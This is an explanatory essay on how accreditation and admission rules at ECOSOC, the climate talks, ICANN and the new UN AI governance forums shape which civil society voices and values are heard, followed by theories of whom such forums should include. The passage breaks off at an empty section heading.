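# How accreditation rules for civil society decide whose values reach AI governance

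## What accreditation is and where it filters voices

Accreditation is an international body's decision to let an outside organisation take part in its meetings. Governments take part by right, but charities, trade unions, professional associations, campaign groups and business lobbies, all of which the United Nations calls nongovernmental organisations (NGOs), have to apply. New forums on AI also need accreditation rules, including the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The oldest rules they could copy date back eighty years.

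The International Dalit Solidarity Network waited about fifteen years for consultative status under those older rules. The UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) grants this status to NGOs, giving them access to UN premises and meetings, and some speaking rights. Dalits are the people whom South Asia's caste systems treat as "untouchable". Dalit organisations and international human rights groups founded the network in 2000, with a small office in Denmark. ISHR, a group that supports human rights defenders at the UN, dates the application to May 2007 in *UN finally grants access to Dalit rights organisation* (2022). The network's own account, in ISHR's *10 years on and anti-discrimination network still blocked from UN consultative status* (2018), dates it to January 2008.

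The application went to the Committee on NGOs, the 19 states that review such requests and recommend decisions to ECOSOC. Members, usually India, kept asking the network questions, and a question usually postpones an application to the next session. IDSN's *A long awaited and hard fought victory for us* counts more than 100 questions over more than 30 sessions. In September 2022 India asked how the network chose its "ambassadors". The United States then called for a vote, and the committee rejected the application by 10 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Non-Governmental Organization Committee, Reviewing 564 Requests for Special Consultative Status* (2022). Cuba's delegate said the negative vote was a response to the way Washington had singled out nine applicants and had nothing to do with the quality of the NGOs' work. On 7 December the full Council overruled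 the committee by 24 votes to 17, with 12 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Economic and Social Council Elects Members to Seven Subsidiary Bodies*.

While it waited, the network could not get a UN badge or hold a side event under its own name. Its members still spoke at the UN, using time that accredited allies gave them.

### The stages of admission

The Dalit network got stuck at the second of seven stages. An organisation that wants to shape a text has to get through all seven, and at any stage it can drop out or lose some of its influence.

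1. Being eligible. The rules set conditions on paper. ECOSOC's *Consultative relationship between the United Nations and non-governmental organizations* (1996), usually cited as resolution 1996/31, requires among other things a headquarters, a democratically adopted constitution and two years of existence.
2. Being vetted. Somebody examines the application and can object to it. At ECOSOC these are states, and an applicant who wants to answer their questions in person must travel to New York, as CIVICUS Lens' *The UN NGO Committee*, from a global alliance of civil society groups, points out.
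3. Being grouped. The body puts the organisation in a class or a constituency, and its later rights often depend on which one.
4. Getting a place. Rooms are finite, so many bodies set a badge quota, the number of people an organisation may send. At climate conferences, observers who follow the negotiations compete for badges with people who only want to visit the exhibition pavilions.
5. Reaching the meeting. This takes a visa, a fare and somebody's salary. IDSN (2025) reports that Dalit activists have met visa denials, and that India's law on foreign funding has cut off money to organisations that spoke out on caste after working with the UN.
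6. Speaking. ECOSOC circulates a written statement of up to 2,000 words in full for organisations in its top class and up to 500 words for the class below. At UN conferences, all the NGOs together may get a single short speech.
7. Seeing drafts. NGOs in consultative status receive documents once the UN has officially circulated them. They are not in the private meetings where delegations settle tactics beforehand.

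The order varies a little. At some bodies a constituency admits its own members, so that vetting and grouping happen in one step.

Small differences in pass rates compound across the seven stages. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 90 percent of business associations and 80 percent of small rights groups get through each stage. Out of 100 starters of each kind, about 48 business associations (0.9⁷ × 100) and 21 rights groups (0.8⁷ × 100) would reach the drafts. A gap that might look like noise at any single stage would leave fewer than half as many rights groups as business associations. Real pass rates will vary between stages, and if one is near zero, the others hardly matter, which is roughly what happened to the Dalit network. Still, someone who checks only the vetting stage for fairness could miss most of the loss.

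### Three bodies with different rules

The UN Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), which deals with economic, social and human rights questions, has the longest experience of admitting NGOs. Under Article 71 of the UN Charter, the Council "may make suitable arrangements for consultation" with organisations that work on its subjects. Resolution 1996/31 sets out these arrangements and sorts organisations into three classes: general status for large ones with broad interests and members in many countries, special status for those with competence in a few fields, and a Roster of those the Council may consult occasionally. Only organisations with general status may propose agenda items.

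Article 71 came out of the 1945 San Francisco conference that wrote the UN Charter. The US State Department had invited 42 national groups to send consultants, according to Seton Hall University's *San Francisco*, and Willetts (1996), in *Consultative Status for NGOs at the UN*, counts the article as an early success for NGO lobbying. *Labor, the UN and the Cold War* (1957) adds that Soviet demands for privileges for the World Federation of Trade Unions, a new and communist-controlled body, contributed to the decision to include the article. One conference committee agreed almost unanimously to admit the federation as an observer, but the steering committee overruled it the next day by 33 to 10. The two accounts are compatible, because the article gave NGOs, including the federation, a consultative role but not a seat.

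In July 1950, while the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council, the Western majority removed two organisations it regarded as communist fronts and demoted a third. One of the two, an association of lawyers, regained its status in 1967, after the committee had expanded to include more African and Asian states. The rules themselves changed much less. Willetts (2001), in *Consultative relationship between the United Nations and non-governmental organisations*, finds that much of the 1996 text repeats clauses from the 1950 version word for word. But the treatment of organisations based in a single country changed in the 1990s, and these groups, previously rare exceptions, gained status in large numbers. The total number of organisations in consultative status rose from 4 in 1946 to 1,226 in 1996 and 5,252 in 2019, according to City, University of London's *The Growth in the Number of NGOs in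 Consultative Status*.

States hold the annual climate conferences under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Article 7(6) of the treaty covers observers, which may attend but not vote. UN agencies can attend automatically, while NGOs must be admitted by the Conference of the Parties, the assembly of the treaty's member states. The admitted NGOs have formed nine constituencies, including environment, business, research and youth, which nominate speakers and help fill places at restricted meetings. These constituencies now also work with individuals and organisations that the conference never admitted. The UNFCCC secretariat welcomes the wider range of voices but says the practice makes the meaning of admission "obsolete".

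The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which oversees the internet's domain name system, is a nonprofit corporation under California law, not a treaty body. The US Department of Commerce set it up in 1998. *Civil society involvement in ICANN* (Gross, 2011) describes a board with sixteen voting members. Three "supporting organisations", each responsible for a policy area, chose two members each, a nominating committee chose eight, the community of individual internet users chose one, and the chief executive held the last seat. Governments could advise the board and had a nonvoting liaison. Companies and noncommercial groups had votes on the council that recommends policy for domains such as .com. This is close to the reverse of the UN arrangement, although outside groups did not all gain equally. Noncommercial users had one of the sixteen votes on the nominating committee,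 while one business constituency had two, and trademark owners, internet providers and domain sellers had further seats.

### Being consulted, observing and voting

The UN Charter distinguishes participation from consultation, though people use the words loosely and a forum that promises to be "inclusive" may mean either. Articles 69 and 70 let UN specialised agencies and states outside the Economic and Social Council "participate, without vote" in its deliberations. Article 71 gives NGOs only consultation. Paragraph 18 of resolution 1996/31 calls the distinction deliberate and fundamental, and rules out giving NGOs the same rights as states outside the Council. A participant without a vote can join the debate as it develops, while a consulted organisation can give its view only when the body allows, and nothing in the resolution obliges any state to answer.

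Observer status overlaps with consultative status. The resolution lets organisations with general or special status sit "as observers" at public meetings, so consultative status is an observer's seat plus some rights to submit statements and be heard. An observer at the climate talks has the seat but depends largely on a constituency or the secretariat for a chance to speak.

A vote is formally the strongest of the three, but its influence depends on what the voters have the power to decide and who drafted the proposal. ICANN's council makes recommendations, and the board makes the final decision. Gross, an advocate for the noncommercial side, complains that staff and their consultants usually write the proposals that the council votes on. At the UN, by contrast, Willetts describes NGOs with no vote drafting resolutions that a friendly delegation then tables as its own, including resolutions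 on baby foods that the World Health Organization passed. Specialised UN conferences also tend to decide by consensus, which makes a formal vote matter even less. A designer of rules for an AI forum should therefore consider who drafts proposals as well as who votes on them.

### Why a filter on organisations is also a filter on priorities

Organisations want different things from an AI forum. A safety institute would probably press for limits on dangerous capabilities, a rights group for limits on surveillance, a trade association for common standards across markets, and a development charity for access to computing power. If the rules make entry easier for one of these than for another, participants hear more about that one's concern, even if nobody intended it. ECOSOC accepts this in its own resolution, where it gives consultation two purposes, expert advice and the expression of "important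 elements of public opinion", and says that the admitted organisations together should reflect the major viewpoints in a balanced way.

The history of the International Planned Parenthood Federation shows fairly directly how accreditation can filter a value. The federation applied for the middle class of consultative status in 1955, and ECOSOC refused because Catholic governments bitterly opposed family planning. It got onto the lowest list in 1964, into the middle class by 1969 and into the top class in 1973, shortly before a world population conference. In 1968 it drafted the resolution on access to family planning information that the International Conference on Human Rights adopted. This doesn't prove that admission changed the outcome, because governments' attitudes to population had shifted before they let the federation in, and the same shift could have carried the resolution without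 it. Accreditation later filtered out a group on the other side too, when Human Life International, which opposes abortion, had its application rejected.

Counts of admitted organisations are weaker evidence. According to figures the UNFCCC secretariat published after the 2021 Glasgow conference, 42.1 percent of the NGOs admitted to the climate talks belong to the environmental constituency, 12.4 percent to the business one, 2.8 percent to that of indigenous peoples and 0.5 percent to that of trade unions. These figures don't reflect the size of each organisation, and one union federation can have more members than hundreds of small charities combined. They also leave out groups that never applied, so they are not enough on their own to show how much of the imbalance the admission rules caused.

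Accreditation explains only part of whose values reach a meeting. Governments bring their own values and settle the main lines of policy at home before the meeting opens, and domestic groups can lobby them there without accreditation. Governments also put NGO people on their delegations. The president of the Planned Parenthood federation once headed Ghana's delegation, and in that role chaired the preparatory committee for a UN population conference.

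The Dalit network got a good deal done before it had status. It submitted reports to the UN's reviews of states' human rights records, and in 2018 it supported a declaration against discrimination based on work and descent, adopted at a consultation that the UN human rights office co-organised. Well-meaning diplomats asked the network why it did not simply give up on its application. The network answered that Dalits should not have to speak as other organisations' "guests". That is partly a point about dignity, but also a practical one, since a host with its own agenda decides how much speaking time to lend and for which subject.

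Admission has not resolved the problem either. In 2025, more than two years after the vote, IDSN reported that UN sanitation and labour programmes still largely omitted the cleaning of latrines and sewers by hand, work it says only Dalits do.

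## How civil society enters AI governance forums now

An organisation that wanted to attend the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had to upload a signed letter and a copy of its delegate's passport. ECOSOC's Committee on NGOs had no part in deciding which organisations could attend. AI forums tend to admit organisations much faster than ECOSOC does, but they put much less on record about how they choose.

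The table compares the Dialogue, the scientific panel that reports to it, the AI summits that began in Britain in 2023, and two older organisations that also work on AI. The older two are the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. Bodies that write binding rules on AI, such as the Council of Europe and the European Union, have separate arrangements for outsiders.

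| Forum | Who may apply | Who decides | What is public about refusals | What entry gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue, Geneva 2026 | Anyone whom an organisation nominates by letter | The UN organisers | No count, grounds or appeal | A place at the meeting and a chance to ask for speaking time |
| UN scientific panel | Individual experts | The Secretary-General proposes 40 names and the General Assembly appoints them | The total number of applicants | A three-year seat and a share in writing the annual report |
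| AI summits | Depends on the host; leaders' sessions are by invitation | The host government | Some hosts name those who came, but not those they turned down | Attendance at some or all sessions |
| OECD digital policy work | Civil society groups, through a council of their own | The council, which the OECD recognises | Members' names only | A voice in committee and expert meetings |
| ITU | Companies, universities and other organisations, usually for a fee | The ITU, with approval from the applicant's government | Members' names only | Work in technical study groups |

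### Getting into the Geneva meeting

The Dialogue's founding text is the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually cited as resolution A/RES/79/325. Paragraph 4 sets up a platform "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders". The resolution does not define a relevant stakeholder, lay down an accreditation procedure or name anyone to judge applications. It does specify that the Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, and that two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary.

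The organisers therefore set the entry rules. A joint secretariat from the ITU, the UN's culture and science agency UNESCO, the UN digital office and the Secretary-General's office supports the Dialogue, and the ITU and UNESCO coordinated the Geneva meeting. On the registration page, the United Nations asked NGOs, universities and companies alike for a nomination letter on official letterhead, signed by the head of the organisation or of the relevant department. People without a formal affiliation could not attend. Every registration was "subject to review and confirmation by the event organizers".

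Organisations could meet this requirement easily. The page contained none of ECOSOC's conditions, and a charity founded that spring could apply on the same terms as one with consultative status. Attending was harder for people whom no organisation employs or represents. A worker who labels training data, or someone who lives beside a data centre, could come only if an organisation agreed to send them. Unregistered community groups would probably have struggled too.

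The same page sorted registrations into "Government, Private Sector, Academia, and Others", which put civil society under "Others". These categories determine what the organisers can count afterwards. A few months earlier, in *GSA Written submission to the UNGD April 2026* (2026), the Global South Alliance had asked the UN to keep civil society distinct from the broader "non-state stakeholders", because these stakeholders do not have equal power or access.

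The organisers' discretion is harder to judge. The registration page gave no grounds for refusal and no way to appeal. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* (2026) describes a closed meeting for people who had been "previously reviewed". Without a count of refusals, outsiders cannot tell whether the organisers turned away almost nobody or a great many people. The Dalit network at least had a public record of questions and votes, whereas an applicant whom the Geneva organisers never confirmed has no such record to take to a friendly government.

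Stakeholders also had little time to arrange travel. The co-chairs' invitation, which the United Nations (2026) sent out on 20 May, set a registration deadline of 25 June. The meeting opened in Geneva on 6 July, so someone who registered on the last day had 11 days to get there. Switzerland is in the Schengen area, where a visa decision normally takes 15 days. People who needed a visa therefore effectively had a shorter registration period than those who didn't.

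Admission also covers only one meeting. ECOSOC status carries over from year to year, but *UN AI Governance*, Global Partners Digital's guide for civil society, advises groups not to assume that entry to one session guarantees entry to the next. It rates the Dialogue "partly open", the middle of three grades, which means that medium barriers make it harder for civil society to take part. The UN has not yet published registration rules for the second meeting, in New York in May 2027.

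### Who came to Geneva

The UN has not published attendance by stakeholder group, and the published totals differ. The UN's *FAQ* on the Dialogue gives more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 stakeholder entities. On 8 July, the day after the meeting closed, co-chair Rein Tammsaar of Estonia spoke of 2,200 participants and 1,800 entities, according to the *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026) by the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, NGOs, academics and investors. *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, by the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, puts attendance at around 4,000. Tammsaar's figures would mean barely more than one person per entity, which seems too few for a meeting that more than 60 ministers attended. The UN's later figures are probably better, but they don't show whether the entities were mostly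 companies, universities or NGOs.

A breakdown of the Dialogue's attendees should not be hard to produce, since everyone had to register under a category. The hosts of a follow-up meeting in Geneva on 8 July produced one for their 180 attendees. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) lists 70 people from civil society, 39 from standards bodies and foundations, 24 academics, 19 government representatives, 17 from industry and 11 from think tanks. These proportions cannot be used to estimate the Dialogue's, because NGOs helped to organise the smaller meeting and attracted people from their own networks.

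The best evidence on who was missing from the Dialogue comes from participants. Five civil society coalitions wrote the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), dated 31 July. They found women and Indigenous Peoples "insufficiently represented throughout the Dialogue" and said governments and other participants had few chances to engage with each other directly. They asked the secretariat to help "critical voices" get visas, especially those from the Global South, to confirm speakers explicitly once they are on the list, and to settle panel changes at least two weeks ahead. They also wanted a way for people who could not attend or get a chance to speak to contribute.

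The read-out contains no head counts, and it comes from people with an interest in more places for civil society. But the other co-chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, made much the same point without that interest. At the meeting on 8 July, she said that indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups were missing, partly because of language barriers. The nomination letter therefore seems unlikely to be the only barrier, since a women's organisation with a letterhead could meet the written rule and still lose out at a later stage.

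Donors that pay for travel can bring their priorities into a meeting through the people they fund. Paragraph 11 of the resolution encourages states, companies and foundations to help people from developing countries take part, through voluntary contributions that the UN makes public. The UN lists four contributors for Geneva: the ASEAN Foundation, the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, the Heinrich Böll Foundation and Slovakia's foreign ministry. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Global Majority AI Fellowship* required candidates to apply both to the UN's call for support and to the foundation. It sought people from countries that receive development aid who work on AI governance, digital rights, data justice, environmental and climate justice, or related fields. These interests are reasonable for a foundation linked to Germany's Green party, but an applicant who wanted to talk about industrial policy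 for small AI firms would have fitted the description less well.

### Written submissions and the groups' priorities

Written submissions were the least selective way into the Dialogue. The UN accepted them from both organisations and individuals before the meeting, and received 1,532. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026), a commentary from the research group Digital Futures Lab, reports that more than half came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent more than any other group.

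The submissions are some of the clearest evidence that the choice of participants affects which priorities reach a forum. Governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, and most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). If the Dialogue had asked only governments, capacity building would have ranked first. Participants chose whether to send a submission, so the rankings don't establish what each group believes worldwide, but the views expressed at meetings also come only from people who attend.

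It is less clear whether the ranking influenced the programme. The resolution lists seven themes, starting with safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The organisers merged them into four clusters: opportunities, divides in capacity, safety, and human rights. Aneja and Gupta take this order as a sign that the UN assumes wider access to AI is desirable in itself. They may be right, but up to two clusters met at the same time, so safety did not necessarily get less attention by being third. They also note that AI in warfare and domestic surveillance were largely missing from the discussions. The resolution does not exclude domestic surveillance, but it limits the Dialogue to non-military matters, so no change to the entry rules could have put warfare on the agenda.

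Several civil society organisations at the 8 July meeting said they had had no chance to engage, and called some of the earlier consultations "more monologue than dialogue". They wanted to know how the UN uses the input it receives. The UN defines inclusion as a genuine opportunity to contribute and to see the contributions "reflected in outcomes". The second half of that definition is hard to meet, and counting submissions cannot show whether the Dialogue met it.

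### Who led the sessions and who could speak

Each of the four clusters had two leaders, one from a government and one from outside government. In May the United Nations invited candidates and asked that those from outside government be senior representatives. Almost 200 people and organisations, including states, sent 366 expressions of interest for the eight roles. The co-chairs chose the leaders after the secretariat did a first analysis. Their criteria included relevance to the theme, expertise, geographic and gender balance, and diversity of perspectives, according to their letter of 8 June (United Nations, 2026).

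Rashid Khan, co-founder of the AI company Yellow.ai, co-led the cluster on opportunities with a minister from Gabon. Jovan Kurbalija of DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats, co-led the cluster on AI divides with Trinidad and Tobago. Rebecca Finlay, who heads Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies founded, co-led the safety cluster with Costa Rica. Linda Bonyo of Lawyers Hub Africa co-led the human rights cluster with Spain.

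The four Geneva leaders are two women and two men, but none of them leads a women's organisation, an Indigenous people's organisation or a trade union. Selection criteria that mention only balance among individuals will not reliably produce representation of groups. The co-chairs also picked the four directly. At the climate talks, a constituency can nominate its own speaker, who then answers to colleagues. The Geneva leaders had no such constituency, so an NGO unhappy with how one of them summed up a session could complain only to the co-chairs who had chosen that leader.

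The role had some substance, since the leaders opened the sessions and helped to settle the programmes and record the main points. Other stakeholders could use an online form to sign up to speak at sessions with a speakers' list, while states used the UN's system for delegations. The UN counted 59 side events, with about 100 more speakers and moderators.

Neither governments nor NGOs negotiated a final text in Geneva. The two ambassadors wrote the summary themselves, which the UN presents as a way for every country to take part on an equal footing. This also meant that admitted organisations lost less by having no vote than they would at a treaty conference. That changes with the second Dialogue, in New York. Under paragraph 8 of the resolution, its co-chairs are to hold "intergovernmental consultations" on common understandings about priority areas, taking contributions from other stakeholders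 into account. An NGO admitted to the New York meeting can therefore still be excluded from the talks that produce agreed language.

### How the UN chose its scientific panel

The same resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members write an annual report on the technology's opportunities, risks and impacts and present it to the Dialogue. All members serve in a personal capacity and no organisation holds a seat, although people sometimes cite the panel as evidence that the process includes civil society. Some members do have a civil society background, including Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, who co-chairs the panel with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

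The process ran in four steps.

1. Individuals applied. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* (2025) asked for an online form and a CV of at most three pages, in English, by 31 October 2025. The post is unpaid. UN employees could not apply, and candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest.
2. UN bodies reviewed the applications, more than 2,600 of them from over 140 countries. António Guterres, in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, names the ITU, the UN digital office and UNESCO as the reviewers.
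3. The Secretary-General put forward 40 names. The resolution told him to weigh expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographic and gender balance, to give "due consideration" to nominations from states, and to take no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation.
4. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026.

About 1.5 percent of applicants got a seat. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel reports 19 women and 21 men, from all five UN regions. An unpaid post with an English application form probably favours people whose employers will cover the cost. Outsiders can at least use the published criteria and the number of applicants to ask how well the selection fits the rules, but they have much less to check in the Geneva registration.

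Appointments normally pass without a vote, but the United States asked for one, calling the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) reports that the list passed by 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained. It had serious reservations about an expert nominated by Russia, citing links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so a state that objected to one candidate could not reject only that person. Under a no-objection rule, Ukraine's complaint alone would have excluded the candidate, and any government could have excluded a scientist who had criticised it.

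The panel needs members who can assess evidence and set aside their employers' interests, so independence from an organisation counts in a candidate's favour. Accreditation is for people who represent others, so an NGO delegate with no mandate from members or a community has a weaker claim to a seat. As a result, a researcher without an institution could apply to help write the UN's scientific report on AI but could not register to attend its presentation in person.

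### The AI summits

Governments have also met at a series of AI summits, where the host controls the guest list. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited a small number of governments, companies, academics and civil society organisations. More than 100 organisations, including the British Trades Union Congress, protested in an open letter that the people AI affects most had little part in the summit.

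The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the participants at the second summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted. Twenty governments attended, along with the European Commission, the OECD and the UN. The list puts academia and civil society under one heading, which includes the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, the Chinese Academy of Science, Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute. These are research bodies, policy institutes and groups concerned with AI safety. The list shows whom the hosts chose to include, but not who asked to attend and was refused.

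The later summits were far larger. France consulted the public online before the Paris meeting of February 2025. In New Delhi in February 2026, India opened the exhibition and many of the sessions to people who registered, but kept the leaders' meetings for invited guests. Saying that someone "attended the summit" is therefore less informative, since it can describe either a visitor to the exhibition or a guest at the leaders' meetings.

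Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Rémy Friedmann of the Swiss foreign ministry described the plans in July 2026, at the meeting that the Global Network Initiative reported on. The Swiss intend to connect existing communities rather than create new ones, strengthen representation of the Global South, and involve stakeholders from the outset. These are aims, and they leave open who will issue the invitations. Building on existing communities also puts groups outside them at a disadvantage, and these would often be the groups López found missing.

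### The OECD, the ITU and China's proposal

The OECD deals with civil society through a permanent intermediary, the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council. Business and trade unions already had long-standing advisory committees when civil society groups asked for a similar channel at a ministerial meeting in Seoul in 2008. The OECD recognised the council the following year. The council sends representatives to the OECD's committee on digital policy and took part in the expert group that did preparatory work for the 2019 OECD principles on AI.

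Civil society groups, rather than individual states, vet the council's members, so a single government cannot stall an application with questions. The groups select partly by belief. The council expects members to support the declaration that the groups adopted in Seoul, which favours privacy, free expression and open access to knowledge. An organisation that thinks governments should have wider powers to monitor online speech, for example, would not fit in, and it has no other route into the committee that is as simple.

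At the ITU the obstacle is money. Besides its 194 member states, the union has more than 1,000 members, including companies, universities and civil society organisations, according to ITU. On the scale it has applied in the mid-2020s, full membership of its standards sector starts at 31,800 Swiss francs a year. An associate, which can work in only one study group, pays 10,600. Universities pay 3,975, or half that in developing countries. The ITU can waive the fee for some international organisations that offer it similar access in return, and an applicant also needs its own government's approval. For a large technology company 31,800 francs is negligible, but for a small rights group it may be most of a salary. The fee applies to organisations whatever their values, but it probably changes the mix of values in a study group.

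The ITU's rules matter for AI because technical standards can settle practical questions, such as how to label synthetic media, before diplomats discuss them. But these rules are a poor guide to access at other forums the ITU helps to run. At the Geneva Dialogue, which it helped to run, a letter was enough to gain entry and attendance was free.

In July 2025, China proposed another body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. Premier Li Qiang presented it as a way to coordinate AI governance and share the technology's benefits with developing countries. The proposal did not include rules for admitting NGOs. Readers can judge how open the organisation is by checking whether its founding agreement admits NGOs and who decides on their applications.

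## Choosing whom the admission rules should represent

When co-chair Egriselda López found some groups missing from Geneva, she was relying on an idea of who ought to have been there. The Dialogue's founding resolution doesn't include one, and nobody can judge whether an entry rule is fair without one. Sharman (2025), for example, points out in *Recognising differentiated affectedness within a global demos* that business organisations far outnumber indigenous ones at the UN climate talks. That looks lopsided to someone who thinks the people climate change hurts most should have the most say, but it may look about right to someone who thinks the talks need companies that can build and finance power stations.

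There are at least five standards for deciding whom a body should hear, and each would admit different people to the same meeting. Much of the theory behind them concerns votes, which outside groups rarely get at the UN. But Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, also count the chance to speak at a meeting as a form of influence, so the arguments apply fairly well to admission rules. The standards can be compared by applying each to a session on software that flags welfare claims as likely fraud, so that an agency can stop the payments before an official has looked at the case.

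### Equal voice for everyone affected

The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Theorists call this the all-affected principle, and an early version of it is the Roman legal maxim that everyone must approve what touches everyone. The intuition is that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives because, as Warren (2017) observes in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, they are otherwise likely to be at the mercy of forces they can hardly control.

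*Proximity Principle, Adieu* (Goodin 2024) argues that the reasons for giving neighbours a vote also support giving one to distant people affected by the same decisions. In the past, neighbours were the people with whom one dealt most often, deeply and predictably, and on the widest range of matters. Proximity was a proxy for these dealings, and it has become a poor one because states and companies now affect people far away. Welfare software could easily have such distant effects, since a firm in one country can sell it to agencies in a dozen others.

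Goodin's defence of equal votes is more limited. A parliament deals with so many subjects that one person's large stake in schools roughly balances another's in farming. Stakes may not balance this way in a body with a single purpose, such as a water board, and an AI forum is probably closer to that than to a parliament. The Dialogue has seven themes, but someone who lives on benefits in a heavily surveilled neighbourhood may have more at stake than most people in several of them.

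The principle also makes it hard to leave anyone out. Dahl relayed a Latin American friend's half-serious suggestion that his people should vote in US elections. AI policy probably affects nearly everybody a little. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's expansive reading is the only coherent one, and that it leaves the principle unable to draw boundaries, which was its original purpose. If everybody counts equally, millions of taxpayers who each save a few cents can outweigh thousands of claimants who lose their rent money.

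Some theorists reply by narrowing what counts as being affected. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, also by Warren, bases inclusion on essential interests in self-development and self-determination. This would presumably include a person whose income stops but not one whose tax bill falls slightly. *Having Enough of a Say* (2025) drops the requirement of equality and objects to political inequality only where some people lack enough of a say. This may be the most usable version for a forum with few seats, which can guarantee a minimum to each affected group but cannot give equal shares to eight billion people. A forum that wants to approximate equality could use regional badge quotas or let individuals elect representatives directly, as ICANN did in 2000.

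### More voice for people affected more

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that power should be distributed in proportion to people's stakes in a decision. A person's stake is the difference that the options make to how well their life goes, so feeling strongly about an issue isn't enough. They give three arguments. First, putting people with a lot to lose under the will of people who are barely affected is disrespectful. Second, people have more control over their own lives if they have the most power over what affects them most. Third, weighting votes by stakes produces better decisions, which they support with a theorem.

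Suppose that stopping flagged payments automatically would give 90 taxpayers 1 unit of wellbeing each and take 20 units from each of 10 claimants. With equal votes the proposal passes by 90 to 10, although the total loss is 200 units and the total gain is only 90. If each vote is weighted by the voter's stake, the proposal fails by 200 to 90. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that, in general, if everyone votes according to their interests, majorities weighted this way rank the options by total wellbeing. The theorem also covers rankings that give priority to people who are badly off. A person's weight in a choice between options x and y is then |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|, where I measures how well the person does under an option and f is a concave function, so a unit of wellbeing counts for more when the person has little. A vote is still necessary because organisers may know how much somebody has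 at stake without knowing which option that person prefers.

Sharman argues for proportionality at the climate talks, where more than two-thirds of accredited NGOs come from the Global North, although the South has more people and climate change generally hits it harder. Some bodies already do this to some extent. Sharman uses a typology by Markus Hasl that sorts bodies into three groups. The first expects affected people to enter along with NGOs in general, the second gives them their own delegations, and the third also gives those delegations extra powers. The International Labour Organization belongs to the third group because it gives priority to trade unions and workers. The climate talks have moved toward the third group in their treatment of indigenous peoples, who gained a constituency in 2001 and in 2018 got half the seats on a working group about local and indigenous knowledge.

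The stakes are hard to measure. The political theorist David Held suggested three levels: strong effects threaten life or life expectancy, moderate ones deprive people of economic, cultural or political opportunities, and weak ones impede self-development and self-expression. A stopped welfare payment would be moderate on this scale, or strong if the claimant can't buy food or medicine. But Held puts obstacles to self-development at the bottom, while Warren treats self-development as an essential interest, so whoever chooses the scale partly decides whose stakes count most. Asking people how much they have at stake doesn't solve this, as Goodin points out, because they have a reason to exaggerate.

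In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca that avoids measuring people's stakes. Everyone gets the same total voting power and divides it among decisions as they like. The drawback is that someone with a great deal at stake in every decision gets no more power than someone with little at stake in any. Setting weights separately for each decision would fix this, but it would require measuring stakes again.

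Sharman concedes that these difficulties are compelling grounds for rejecting proportionality, but defends it as an ideal to strive for. An institution can stay open to groups that identify themselves as affected, and revise its arrangements as they make their case. This seems good enough for a rough ranking. A forum can put people who may lose their income ahead of people who may lose a few minutes without knowing the exact ratio between their stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey don't insist on exact proportions either. Sharman's reply is less convincing on who gets to make a case. Groups that won recognition at the climate talks needed knowledge, networks and money as well as a good claim, and migrants, displaced people and the urban poor still have no constituency there.

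### Voice for people with relevant knowledge

ECOSOC consults NGOs partly for their expertise, and research organisations make up just over a quarter of accreditations at the climate talks. *'Global Civil Society'* (Anderson and Rieff, 2005) sharply attacks inflated claims for NGOs and favours competence and efficiency as the measure of success. Competence is an attractive standard because a rule based on a technical mistake can fail everybody, whatever their values. Delegates who don't know how often fraud software flags honest claimants can't set a sensible limit on its use. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that better-informed people might have more power where everyone has the same interests and differs only in information.

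Taxpayers, claimants and software companies have different interests. John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject this because expertise helps people judge whether a policy will reach its goal, but doesn't necessarily help them understand other people's interests or make them want to advance those interests. A statistician can estimate how many flags are wrong, but statistics can't determine how many wrongly stopped payments a society should tolerate.

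Experts can still have a lot of influence by persuading others, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey consider legitimate if a delegate changes position because the evidence is good. Outsiders at the Dialogue have no votes, so knowledge is a safer criterion there than in an election, but giving a statistician a speaking slot leaves one fewer for claimants. A forum can reduce this conflict by counting experience as knowledge. Sharman describes organisations of affected people that offer local knowledge and first-hand testimony, and someone who has spent three months appealing against a wrong flag probably knows things about the system that its designers don't.

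### Voice for organisations with members

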